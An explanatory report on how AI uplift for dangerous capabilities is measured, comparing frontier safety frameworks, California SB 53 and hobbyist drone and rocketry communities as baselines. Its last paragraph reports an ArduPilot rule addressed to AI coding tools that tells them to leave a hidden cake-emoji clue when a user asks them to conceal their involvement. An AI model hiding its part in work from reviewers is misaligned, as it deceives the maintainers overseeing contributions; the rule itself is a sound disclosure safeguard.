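# Hobbyist communities as the baseline for measuring what AI adds to dangerous capability

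## What uplift means and why the comparison decides the answer

Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. AI companies, governments and independent researchers measure it mostly for dangerous capabilities. They want to know, for instance, whether a chatbot would bring someone with little training closer to making a biological weapon. In a typical study, some participants attempt a task with the AI system, others attempt it without the system, and the researchers compare the results.

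Measured uplift depends heavily on what the comparison group has to work with. Long before AI assistants existed, people learned technical skills from books, search engines, videos and hobbyist communities, which are groups of amateurs who share designs, software, advice and practice in a technical field, online or in person. Examples include drone builders, amateur rocketeers and members of community biology labs. If a study gives its comparison group only a search engine, the measured uplift includes all the help the AI system provides beyond that, even help that a club or forum would have given for free.

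### Counterfactuals, control groups and baselines

The counterfactual is what the same people would have achieved without the AI system. Nobody can observe this, because a person who has done a task with AI cannot then do it fresh without AI. Researchers therefore compare them with other people. In a randomized controlled trial, they randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI system, so that the two groups are alike on average at the start. The group without the AI system is the control group.

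In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies, and they distinguish a control group from a baseline. A control group belongs to one study and lets researchers work out the effect of AI within it. A baseline is a broader reference point for judging the size of that effect across studies or over time.

Suppose a government wants to know how much AI has added since 2022, and a trial this year gives its control group web search but no AI models. The government's baseline is what people could do in 2022, while the control group shows what people can do with web search today. The trial answers the government's question only to the extent that the two are similar, and even a perfectly run trial can mislead a reader who assumes they are.

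Control groups vary a good deal. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described some studies that allow basic internet search or non-AI tools, and others that provide human experts or different software. One expert cited studies of the coding assistant Copilot, where any gain is a gain over an earlier tool because programmers already had autocomplete.

The word "uplift" is also used inconsistently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from AI access, while the UK AI Safety Institute applies it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, which involves no human participants. The word also suggests improvement, though the effect can be zero or negative. For a comparison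 with hobbyists, only the effect on people matters, whether it helps or hinders them.

### Two measures of the same result

Most uplift results come down to two success rates, one with AI and one without. There are two basic ways to compare them:

- difference in success rates = rate with AI − rate without AI
- risk ratio = rate with AI ÷ rate without AI

("Risk" is a borrowing from medical statistics. It means the probability of the outcome, which in an uplift study is success at the task.)

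The two measures can put tasks in opposite orders. The figures below are invented.

| Invented task | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% | 2 percentage points | 2.0 |
| B | 40% | 60% | 20 percentage points | 1.5 |

AI matters more for task A by the risk ratio, because it doubles the success rate. By the risk difference, it matters ten times more for task B, because among 1,000 people attempting each task, AI would add 20 successes on A and 200 on B. The ratio is also unstable when success is rare. In a trial with 50 people in each group, success rates of 2% and 4% represent only one and two successes.

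*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. That seems right as a default. Even so, the two extra successes per hundred attempts in task A could matter enormously if each could kill many people.

Published figures sometimes mix the measures. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a difference of roughly 12 percentage points. The same result appears as 4.16 times more accurate, although 17 divided by 5 is 3.4. The larger number is probably an odds ratio, which divides successes by failures in each group before comparing the groups. An odds ratio overstates the risk ratio whenever AI helps.

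Both measures depend on the comparison group as well as the AI system. Suppose the 40% in task B came from people with web search, and members of a hobbyist club, also without AI, would have managed 55%. Compared with the club, the 60% achieved with AI is a gain of 5 points and a risk ratio of about 1.1.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk of harm a technology adds beyond what existing technology already makes possible. Because society has defences, a technology can add little marginal risk even if it gives people a lot of uplift, meaning that it greatly improves their performance at a task. For example, a tool that makes its users much better at writing fraudulent emails adds little risk if spam filters catch those emails anyway.

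The demand that AI researchers make this comparison comes mainly from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which turned earlier advice into a procedure. A policy brief by some of the same researchers, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises, had urged people to judge open models against closed models or pre-existing technologies. European transport regulation had already applied a similar idea, requiring that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

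Its subject was open-weight models, meaning AI models whose parameters anyone can download and run. Critics feared that such models would help with biological attacks, cyberattacks and fraud. Other researchers replied that much of the worrying material was already public. Language models could produce accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and so could a search of the internet. Kapoor and colleagues thought the two sides were often answering different parts of the question, and they set out six steps for a complete answer, adapted from threat modelling in computer security:

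1. Identify the threat. Name the misuse, describe how someone would carry it out, and state who that someone is and what resources they have.
2. Describe the existing risk, as it would be without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical ones such as spam filters and legal ones.
4. Present the evidence of marginal risk. Given the existing risk and defences, does the model repeat what people could already do, or does it add something?
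5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against whatever is new, including by using AI for defence.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then tried the procedure on two cases. They judged that the open-weight models of early 2024 posed a low marginal risk for automated flaw-finding, because attackers had long had free software for finding security flaws and defenders could run the same tools. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Image-editing software had made such images possible for years, but open-weight models let non-experts make them, and users could adapt a model to depict a particular person. So the marginal risk depends not only on whether there is an older way of doing the same harm, but also on how many people could use it and how easily.

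Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said the studies were not necessarily flawed, but did not show on their own that open-weight models had increased risk. They also acknowledged that the framework offers no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit and cannot deal with dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

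The idea spread quickly. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that AI companies were increasingly focused on marginal risk, and several have written some version of the idea into their safety policies. Risk modellers have also quantified it. The method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert review, and then estimates what the models add.

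Practice has changed more slowly than policy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) recommends testing open-weight models against existing tools before release, and reports that most evaluations still do not do so systematically. This is partly because uplift studies are difficult to run, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the reasons for its substantial uncertainty about biological and chemical risk.

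Another objection is to the comparison itself: if each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk can climb while every release looks acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore treats comparison with web search as useful, but comparison with every other available AI model as a slippery slope, since some existing models lack adequate safeguards. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues more bluntly that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for putting lives at risk, and that this reasoning works against the cooperation that would reduce the total risk.

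These objections are strongest when a company compares itself with its rivals. They apply less to a comparison with what hobbyists could do before AI assistants arrived, because a company cannot raise that baseline by releasing another model. But one part of the objection still applies in full. If amateurs could already do something dangerous, a small uplift means that AI has added little to the danger, which may still be too high.

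### What a hobbyist community offers

Hobbyist communities belong to the second step of the six-step framework, which describes what people can already do. They are easy to underrate because outsiders mostly see their websites. They offer at least four things, and AI compares differently with each.

The most visible thing hobbyist communities offer is written information, including guides, build diaries, and years of archived questions and answers. A search engine finds much of this, and a language model can often summarise it. But a lack of information may not be what holds people back. Kapoor and colleagues noted that in biology the stronger obstacles might come later, after a person has read everything available.

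Communities also share working software and kits, which replace some of the information a person would otherwise need. Someone who installs a finished program does not have to understand the problem its writers solved. An evaluation that tests only whether AI can explain that problem may be measuring a skill that hobbyists have not needed for years.

Hobbyists also get answers from other people. A beginner describes what went wrong, someone more experienced asks a question back, and together they find a fault that the beginner could not have named or searched for. An AI assistant comes closest to replacing this kind of help, and it replies immediately, at any hour.

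Finally, some communities offer supervised practice, in which an experienced member watches a newcomer work, corrects mistakes and often stops dangerous ones. This is the hardest of the four to provide remotely. Videos help a little, but they provide no feedback on the viewer's own work.

Ordinary web search covers the written information fairly well. It can lead people to software and kits, though they must still get them to work. It offers only old answers to other people's questions, and no supervision. The eight-week laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) limited its control group to this kind of help. Participants could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube and could read discussion forums, but the researchers barred them from creating accounts or posting. The rule makes sense for imitating a novice (a person with little or no practical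 experience of the task) who learns without outside help. However, it also means that only the group with an LLM could ask questions. Some of any gain in such a design may come from having anyone to ask, and a friendly forum might have produced that part of the gain too.

### Two ways to get the comparison wrong

If the baseline is too weak, evaluators credit AI with capability that hobbyists already had. A company may then restrict a useful model to block help that people can still get from a forum, and officials may monitor chatbots while leaving that older route open. Exaggerated findings also make people less likely to believe the next one, which might be correct.

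Too strong a baseline, by contrast, understates what AI adds. Most people never join a drone club or a community lab. They may live too far away, lack the time or money, or feel too embarrassed to ask a beginner's question in front of experts. Someone planning harm has a further reason to stay away, because other members are likely to ask what the project is for. An AI system may refuse to help such a person, but any help it gives is private. A study that used skilled hobbyists as its only comparison would also have missed the change in faked sexual images. People skilled with image-editing software could make them long before AI, and the harm grew when everyone else could too.

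The right counterfactual depends on whose ability is in question. In the invented figures for task B, AI adds 5 points for a person who would otherwise have joined the club and 20 for a person who would otherwise have searched the web alone. A trial that gave everyone in its control group access to the club would measure only the 5-point gain, and readers couldn't infer the 20-point gain from its results.

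## Choosing what AI is compared with

AI companies and lawmakers often choose the baseline before anyone runs a trial. Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which state how capable a model must become before the company adds stronger safeguards. Many of these thresholds depend on what people could do without the model, but companies describe this baseline differently, so one framework can include a drone forum or community lab that another excludes.

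### OpenAI and the tools of 2021

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its closest tracking for capabilities whose risks meet five criteria. One is that the harmful outcome is "net new", meaning that people cannot currently cause it with existing tools and resources without frontier AI (the most advanced models). OpenAI gives tools and resources available in 2021 as its example. The test also depends on scale, cost and who is acting, so an outcome that experts can already cause may be net new if AI lets novices cause it, or lets anyone cause it far more cheaply.

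A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry by giving novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so the baseline contains no modern chatbot. To judge whether AI is speeding up its own research, OpenAI instead compares its researchers with how they worked in 2024.

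"Unlimited access" describes a stronger baseline than most trials can offer, since participants have a fixed number of hours. But "tools" is narrower than the "tools and resources" of the net-new test. It covers the free software and kits that hobbyists use, but would hardly cover a stranger's help on a forum, which is a resource. OpenAI does not mention help from other people in either definition.

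OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, sorts models into tiers. A Tier 1 model offers minimal advantage over search engines and public information, or gives minor uplift. The Tier 2 definition repeats the 2021 baseline and gives the example of help "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts" that a non-specialist would struggle to get from the open internet or manuals.

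In that example, talking to a knowledgeable club mentor counts as direct interaction with an expert, so the mentor represents the standard a Tier 2 model reaches rather than part of the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI seems to assume that the non-specialist has nobody like that to ask. This is true of most people but not of an active club member, to whom a Tier 2 model might add fairly little. A forum is harder to classify, because it is on the open internet and some of the people replying are experts.

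### Google, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, does not specify a date for its baseline. A model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources uplift that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. A footnote defines "additional" as "relative to a baseline without generative AI".

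Read literally, Google's baseline includes everything hobbyists do today without generative AI. It therefore covers a free program that volunteers wrote by hand in 2024, which OpenAI's baseline excludes. But nobody can now observe a world without generative AI, because volunteers write code with AI assistants and forum members paste in chatbot answers. An evaluator has to guess what those communities would look like without it.

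Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the one for known kinds of weapon if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic does not state what it compares this help with, nor did it for its 2025 threshold, the ability to "significantly assist" such people.

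Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline already includes capable chatbots, so only what a newer model adds to them counts. Hobbyist communities matter little here because the obstacle is a shortage of world-leading specialists. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May 2026 to follow the threat more closely. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, with its own capability tiers, for the Californian law.

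Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* tested whether AI would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Its successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, tests whether AI would "substantially contribute" to one. Under the older wording, a company could conclude that a model had not crossed the line because a skilled club or an open-source project offered another way to the same result. That defence is weaker now, since a model can contribute substantially to something people could also have managed another way. Meta does compare each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, but this measures the model against other AI, not against people working without it.

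Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* comes closest to naming hobbyists. Its threshold is material "uplift" beyond other publicly available research or existing tools. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, turned this into a definition that a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift could use. Their paper, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, gives ordinary internet search, open literature and "community forums" as examples of public research and tools.

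### Putting a number on uplift

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give no figure for "meaningful", "uplift" or "significantly" in these thresholds, and Meta's general definition gives none for "substantially". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored earlier versions of twelve companies' frameworks and found that companies often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

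Gupta and colleagues do give numbers. In their study, participants wrote plans with or without a model, and experts who didn't know which was which graded them on accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, among other things. Uplift counts as material if at least one of these measures passes two tests:

- The improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for testing many measures at once.
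- The improvement is at least 10% of the measure's range. On a scale from 0 to 100%, that means 10 percentage points.

Both tests must hold when people use the model to write a plan from scratch and when they use it to improve a plan they wrote without it.

A rule like this stops a company from deciding what "material" means after seeing the results. But it measures the absolute difference, so it can miss large relative changes. A doubling from 2% to 4%, as in the invented task A, would fall far short of the 10-point threshold.

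A fixed threshold also doesn't determine what AI should be compared with. Suppose, with invented figures, that plans score an average of 30% with a search engine and 42% with AI, and that this 12-point gain is large enough to count. If the comparison group could also consult an active forum and averaged 35%, the gain from the same model would be 7 points, too small to count. Gupta and colleagues include forums in their definition, but they gave their control group internet access through a traditional search engine. A search engine leads people to a forum's old discussions, but does not in itself give them anyone to talk to.

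Hobbyists can also be the people AI helps. In chemistry and biology, Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone whose experience went beyond an unfinished degree in the subject, or the professional or recreational equivalent. A seasoned amateur would probably have been too skilled to take part. Yet the same person could count as a novice under OpenAI's definition, which requires only a basic relevant background and sets no upper limit. A trial that excludes experienced amateurs cannot show how much AI would help them.

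### California's exclusion for public information

*California SB 53* (2025) gives public information a role in law. The Act requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could do so by, for example, providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

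Lawmakers then excluded from the definition any risk from information that a model outputs if that information is already publicly available, "in a substantially similar form", from something other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). Developers' duties to assess and report depend on the definition, so they do not cover the excluded risks. The exclusion was partly a political concession. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September, lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

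The exclusion requires a source other than a foundation model, so a company could cite a hobbyist website but not a rival's chatbot. The exclusion has no cut-off date, so a tutorial that an amateur publishes tomorrow could take a model's similar output outside the definition.

The Act does not define "publicly accessible" or "substantially similar form". A forum that anyone can read is surely publicly accessible, but one that shows its pages only to approved members might not be. It is also unclear how to treat an answer that a member copied from a chatbot, since people find it on the forum but a foundation model produced it.

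The difference between information and assistance creates a larger uncertainty. A model might draw on thirty public discussions, pick out the few facts that fit one user's circumstances, and guide that user through a problem. Each fact is public, but the guidance as a whole may not exist anywhere in a similar form. The word "form" seems to favour treating such help as new, but a company could still argue that it isn't by assessing each fact separately.

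Another exclusion relevant to open-source projects covers harm from a model used with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If a free program did nearly all the work and a chatbot only explained how to install it, the chatbot's developer would have a good argument that the risk lay outside the Act.

In the European Union, an AI model can instead be compared with other AI models. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an example safety framework based mainly on the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice. The framework has a section on "similarly safe or safer models", a comparison that does not include forums or mentors.

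### Where forum members, mentors and open-source projects fit

The table applies each stated reference point to three kinds of help that hobbyists can get. Several entries are interpretations because the reference point's wording doesn't mention any of these kinds of help.

| Text | Forum members who answer questions | Club mentor | Open-source project |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Perhaps a "resource", probably not a "tool" | Perhaps a "resource", probably not a "tool" | Counts if it was available in 2021 |
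| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, Tier 2 | Unclear: on the open internet, but some are experts | Resembles the expert help that the AI matches | Counts if it was available in 2021 |
| Google | Count if they work without generative AI | Counts if working without generative AI | Counts if it does not depend on generative AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | Count, as "community forums" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but fits "tools" |
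| State of California | Public answers count; private ones probably do not | Advice given in person is probably not public | Public code and instructions count |

The table omits Anthropic's threshold for known weapons and Meta's general definition because neither includes a non-AI reference point to compare any of the three with.

Material that people can read or download fits most of these definitions easily, but people who give help do not. An evaluator who wants a comparison that nobody will dispute is therefore likely to choose a search engine, which is also cheap and easy to supply but leaves out the help that people give.

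### Can public information be uplift?

People often respond to warnings about AI by arguing that the model made no difference because everything it produced was already on the internet.

A frightening answer from a chatbot shows what the chatbot can produce, but not how much further its user can get than someone with a search engine. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, experts judged between 19% and 69% of the model's instruction to be at expert level, depending on the weapons domain, but uplift over the search engine was material in only one of the four domains. The model may still have helped in the other three, because a real improvement could have fallen below the threshold for material uplift. Participants only wrote plans, so the study could not test whether anyone would have succeeded in practice.

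The argument wrongly assumes that a person could have used the facts because they are public. People pay accountants even though tax law is public. A beginner with thirty contradictory forum discussions has to work out which are correct, which are out of date and which apply to the problem at hand. Gupta and colleagues therefore see part of the danger in the time, skill and judgement that a model might save someone who is turning scattered information into a coherent plan. Those savings could count as uplift even if the model never revealed a secret.

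OpenAI's net-new test fits this view because it considers who can act and at what cost. However, OpenAI treats some of this help as minor. Its examples for Tier 1 include gathering public information within a field and troubleshooting common failures, while help that resembles a conversation with an expert belongs to Tier 2. So collecting and explaining public facts can help a great deal or hardly at all.

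Active hobbyist communities complicate the choice of baseline because, like chatbots, they gather information, tailor it to the person asking and answer questions. If such help counts as uplift when it comes from a chatbot, it also counts when it comes from a forum, so a measure of AI uplift should include only what AI adds beyond the forum. AI may add little for common beginners' problems, because somebody has usually asked the question before and a search engine can still find the exchange, including the follow-up questions.

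A forum compares less well with AI when a problem is unusual, or when someone needs twenty answers in one evening, because volunteers are not always available or patient. But the biggest limit on using communities as a baseline is their subject matter. People who enjoy helping a stranger get a model aircraft to fly straight may not be willing to help with a weapon. A harmful project may need both ordinary skills that clubs gladly teach and help that they would refuse to give. An active community is a fair baseline only for the ordinary skills.

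What AI adds depends on whether this particular person would otherwise have found people able and willing to help, which in turn depends on what the members of a given community know and what they share with strangers. Finding a web page that contains the same facts as the model's answer isn't enough to settle this.

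## What drone and rocketry hobbyists already share, and what they hold back

Within each hobby, drone flyers and amateur rocketeers taught each other for years before they could ask a chatbot. A newcomer can buy a ready-to-fly drone and learn alone, but has to go through an association to fly a large rocket, because shops don't sell the motors to the general public. Since people enter the two hobbies so differently, an evaluator needs a separate baseline for each.

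### Who flies drones

The most detailed counts come from the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires recreational flyers to register if their aircraft weighs between 0.55 and 55 pounds. Registration opened in December 2015, and flyers had made more than 1.66 million registrations by the end of 2025. Only about 323,000 were valid during 2025, down from 392,000 the year before. The FAA estimates that those flyers have roughly 1.6 million aircraft, with a low estimate of 0.41 million and a high estimate of 1.93 million.

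Most recreational flyers are drone users rather than club members with a workshop. In the FAA's survey for 2025, 71% of the recreational flyers who described themselves flew drones but not model aircraft. They averaged 1.8 aircraft and 26 flights in the year, three of them at organised flying sites. The 17% who flew model aircraft but not drones averaged 13.5 aircraft and 143 flights, 120 of them at organised sites. Another 10% flew both. These percentages are rough because fewer than a quarter of the people invited took part, and people with three or more registered aircraft made up a third of respondents but 8% of registrants.

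A typical drone owner flies every couple of weeks, usually away from any club, and probably gets help online or not at all. Model flyers mostly fly near other model flyers, who can see what went wrong.

American rules push some home builders towards those sites too. The FAA requires drones to broadcast their identity and location, and has fully enforced the rule since March 2024. Home-built drones without the broadcasting equipment can fly only at recognised sites, of which there were 2,655 at the end of 2025.

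The size of the organised hobby is hard to establish. The Academy of Model Aeronautics' *October 25 2025 Minutes* (2025) record that membership peaked at about 150,000 in 2002 and has fallen since, but its *AMA Member Safety Handbook* (2023) gives a membership of more than 180,000. One of these figures is wrong unless the academy counted members in two different ways.

Every recreational flyer in the United States must pass a safety test, and people had earned over 1.25 million certificates by 2025. The test covers safety and regulations, so it doesn't measure whether someone can build or repair an aircraft.

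### Free autopilots

An autopilot is software that steadies an aircraft and can fly it along a planned route. Hobbyists and students wrote two of the most widely used open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, about a decade or more before ChatGPT.

ArduPilot grew out of DIY Drones, a website Chris Anderson started in 2007 while building an unmanned aircraft around a Lego robotics kit, according to ArduPilot's timeline. In 2009 he and Jordi Muñoz founded 3D Robotics, which released the first ArduPilot circuit board. Muñoz opened the code repository that November, and contributors later adapted the software to helicopters, boats and ground vehicles. By late 2012 other people were already copying one of the company's boards. When 3D Robotics cut jobs and stopped funding the project directly in 2016, the contributors formed a non-profit and continued the work. ArduPilot now reports that more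 than a million vehicles use its software and that hobbyists are its largest group of users.

The drone software PX4 grew out of a student project at ETH Zurich. In 2008 Lorenz Meier, a master's student there, wanted to make a drone fly itself using computer vision, and he recruited 14 fellow students to help. They won a European competition the next year and released their software for anyone to use. According to Auterion, a company Meier later co-founded, they scrapped three years of work in 2011 and started again, which led to PX4. The PX4 project now reports "millions of vehicles" in commercial, defence and research use.

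ArduPilot and PX4 shared hardware and worked together for years under different licences. ArduPilot uses the GPLv3 licence, under which anyone who distributes a modified version must make the modified source code available. PX4 uses a BSD licence, which lets a company keep its changes private. In 2016, by ArduPilot's account, the top-tier members of the Dronecode Foundation's board outvoted the lower tier and removed the GPLv3 projects. The foundation, which belongs to the Linux Foundation, still hosts PX4.

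PX4, the open-source drone autopilot software, is no longer mainly a hobby project. Auterion describes a shift from academics and enthusiasts to people who use PX4 in products. The Dronecode Foundation attributes 38% of 2024 contributions to Auterion alone and 41% to people who were self-employed or had no affiliation. A hobbyist baseline should still include software that companies paid to develop, since amateurs can download it for free.

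Drone racing developed alongside these projects and became an organised sport in the mid-2010s. Pilots steer by live video from the drone's own camera, which is called first-person-view (FPV) flying. Many racers use Betaflight, another open-source program that volunteers maintain. Racers also post many videos of their builds and flights. The videos show what is possible, but steering a fast drone through a gate takes practice.

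Beginners can get plenty of help with the software. ArduPilot's users answer questions on a public forum, Discord and Facebook. A simulator runs the real flight code on an ordinary computer, so a whole class of students can crash simulated vehicles without breaking real ones. ArduPilot suggests that people who want to start quickly buy a ready-to-fly vehicle.

That suggestion is a reason to read the installation figures carefully. A million vehicles running ArduPilot is good evidence that the software works and is easy to get. But many commercial drones come with it installed, so the figure doesn't show that a million people could have set it up themselves. Both autopilots clearly count under a definition such as OpenAI's "tools available in 2021", but download counts don't show how far a particular novice would have got with them.

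### Rocketry and its associations

Organised rocketry is a much smaller hobby. More than 100,000 people have joined the National Association of Rocketry since 1957, but in December 2024 it had "over 9,000 active members", according to its *Message from the President* (2024). The other large American association, the Tripoli Rocketry Association, specialises in high-power rockets and also has members from 22 other countries. Some groups are tiny. The Reaction Research Society, which supports amateur and research rocketry, had 41 members eligible to vote, according to its *2025 Executive Council Election Results* (2025).

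Many more people encounter rocketry at school. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Gabriel Chapter Recruits, Talks STEM at American Rocketry Challenge Final* (2026) reports that the American Rocketry Challenge, a student contest, attracted 1,107 teams in 2026 and has had more than 100,000 competitors since it began. These students design and build model rockets, and many of them may never move on to high-power rocketry, where the restrictions begin.

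Hobbyists classify motors by total impulse, which is average thrust multiplied by burning time. Each class has a letter and allows up to twice the total impulse of the class before it. A rocket is high-power if it has a motor above 160 newton-seconds or exceeds other limits, such as the one on weight. High-power motors aren't sold over the counter, and the National Association of Rocketry says adults need certification to buy and use them. It
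uses the same three certification levels as the Tripoli Rocketry Association.

| Level | Motor classes | Maximum total impulse | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H and I | 640 newton-seconds | Build, fly and recover a rocket |
| 2 | J, K and L | 5,120 newton-seconds | Hold Level 1, pass a written exam, then make a successful flight |
| 3 | M, N and O | 40,960 newton-seconds | Hold Level 2, have experienced members review the project, then make a witnessed flight |

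The last step is the most closely supervised. The Tripoli Rocketry Association's *Level 3 Certification* procedure requires the candidate to have already made three successful flights at Level 2. The candidate picks two advisers from a technical panel and sends them a complete design. Both must approve it before building starts, and they can ask the candidate to rework parts of it. The candidate builds the rocket personally and keeps the advisers informed. At least one adviser watches the flight and inspects the rocket afterwards. The candidate fails if the rocket is too damaged to fly again safely.

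The National Association of Rocketry's *High Power Rocketry Certifications* requires candidates to log at least three Level 2 flights before starting the Level 3 process. Under the association's *Level 3 HPR Certification* procedure, dated June 2024, a mentor also judges whether the candidate has enough experience to start. Two witnesses inspect the rocket before launch, and either can reject the attempt. The flight also needs an FAA waiver.

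The National Association of Rocketry reminds members that certification does not exempt them from federal aviation rules, state and local law, or fire codes. The association runs a separate programme for members aged 14 to 17 because the law limits who may buy and handle the motors. These teenagers can fly rockets in the Level 1 range after answering at least 22 of 25 exam questions correctly. In the equivalent programme at the Tripoli Rocketry Association, an adult mentor takes full responsibility for every flight.

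All this supervision is meant to prevent accidents, but the National Association of Rocketry calls the programme "not foolproof" and warns that one good flight doesn't guarantee consistently safe ones. Hochheimer gave an example in a message to members in October 2024. His team of Level 3 flyers launched a rocket that had flown successfully for eight years. It failed to separate properly, came down fast and buried about six feet of its body in the Nevada desert, well away from spectators. The team examined the wreck, couldn't find the exact cause, and stopped flying its other rockets until a ground test had gone well.

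Such an account is useful to a beginner because it shows how experienced people respond when something fails for no obvious reason. Few beginners would know to search for this. Those who join a club can also watch experienced members work through such failures in person.

### What people decline to share

ArduPilot's developers give their software away but limit the help they offer. In their code of conduct (ArduPilot, 2018), they promise not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems using ArduPilot". If they have reason to think a vehicle may be used as a weapon, they are supposed to try to understand what the work is for. The weapons rule applies even when they aren't representing the project, and maintainers can remove contributions or ban people who break it. A companion program, the ArduPilot Methodic Configurator, has a similar rule.

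In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a user was upset to see military drones using hobby products. A developer called it regrettable and explained that the team had voted some years earlier to keep the project out of weaponised systems. In another thread, *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?*, someone asked about Ukraine and was told that the project would not discuss military matters.

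But the promise covers only the developers' own conduct. ArduPilot's *License (GPLv3)* allows anyone to use the software without the team's permission, and armies and armed groups have used hobby drones regardless of the volunteers' wishes. PX4, another open-source project, takes a different position and openly lists defence among its uses.

Rocketeers instead hold back information by controlling who has access to it. Some of their conversation is on a members-only forum run by the National Association of Rocketry, so a search engine won't find it. More importantly, much of the advice for Level 3 certification comes from a mentor who has seen the plans and knows the candidate's experience. Anyone who wants that advice has to show the project to someone who understands it, although the associations didn't create mentoring to screen people for bad intentions.

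American export-control law also limits what hobbyists share. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, sharing controlled technical data with a foreign national can count as an export even if both people are in the United States, which matters to clubs with members from abroad. Information already in the public domain is generally exempt, so the law should affect new, specialised help more than old forum posts.

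Individuals also keep things to themselves, out of caution, for commercial reasons or because writing up a project is tedious. These decisions are almost impossible to count, because when a forum contains nothing on a subject, its members may never have worked on it, or several may have done so and chosen not to post.

A baseline that assumes hobbyists share everything they know is therefore too strong, especially for harmful tasks. If an evaluator compares AI with "the ArduPilot community" on a weapons-related task, the control group should have the free software and its public documentation, since anyone can download them. It should not have help from the developers, who have promised not to assist with such tasks.

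### A different baseline for each field

An evaluator can reproduce much of the hobbyist baseline for drones in an ordinary trial. Within a day or two, participants could have a finished drone, free software, a simulator and an account on a public forum. They would mainly lack time to practise. If AI helped them complete a basic setup task, the evaluator would have to check whether a ready-made product would have made the task unnecessary.

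High-power rocketry is harder to reproduce because it depends so heavily on people and procedures. With good mentors, the early stages can go quickly. The University of Minnesota's *GOPHER Program Passes Rocketry Milestone* (2025) describes a four-week course in which experienced students help newcomers build a Level 1 rocket. The programme has completed more than 80 launches. A Level 3 candidate, however, needs Level 2 experience, approved plans and a suitable launch, so even a trial as long as the eight-week biology study would probably end before a newcomer qualified.

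A rocketry trial whose control group used a search engine would compare AI with someone learning alone, which is not how people normally reach Level 3 certification. It also wouldn't show whether participants could legally obtain a motor or find somewhere to fly it, because a chatbot's advice doesn't certify them.

Evaluators also need to decide which hobbyists to use as the baseline. The average drone owner in the FAA's survey has one or two aircraft and rarely visits a flying site, while a long-standing ArduPilot contributor may understand the software better than many professionals. A study that uses such a contributor to represent drone hobbyists will greatly overstate what most hobbyists could do without AI.

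### Hobbyists who already use AI

Some people now use AI to write hobby software. By early 2026 ArduPilot had published guidelines for contributions made with tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. Contributors must disclose the AI's part in the work, understand every line and take full responsibility for it. They mustn't flood the project with poor AI-generated changes or paste chatbot answers into discussions, because maintainers "want to interact with humans, not chatbots". ArduPilot's ban on code that supports weaponization also applies to AI-assisted contributions.

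Part of the document is addressed to the AI tools. If a user asks a tool to hide its involvement, the tool is supposed to add a cake emoji to the description as a secret clue for the reviewer.

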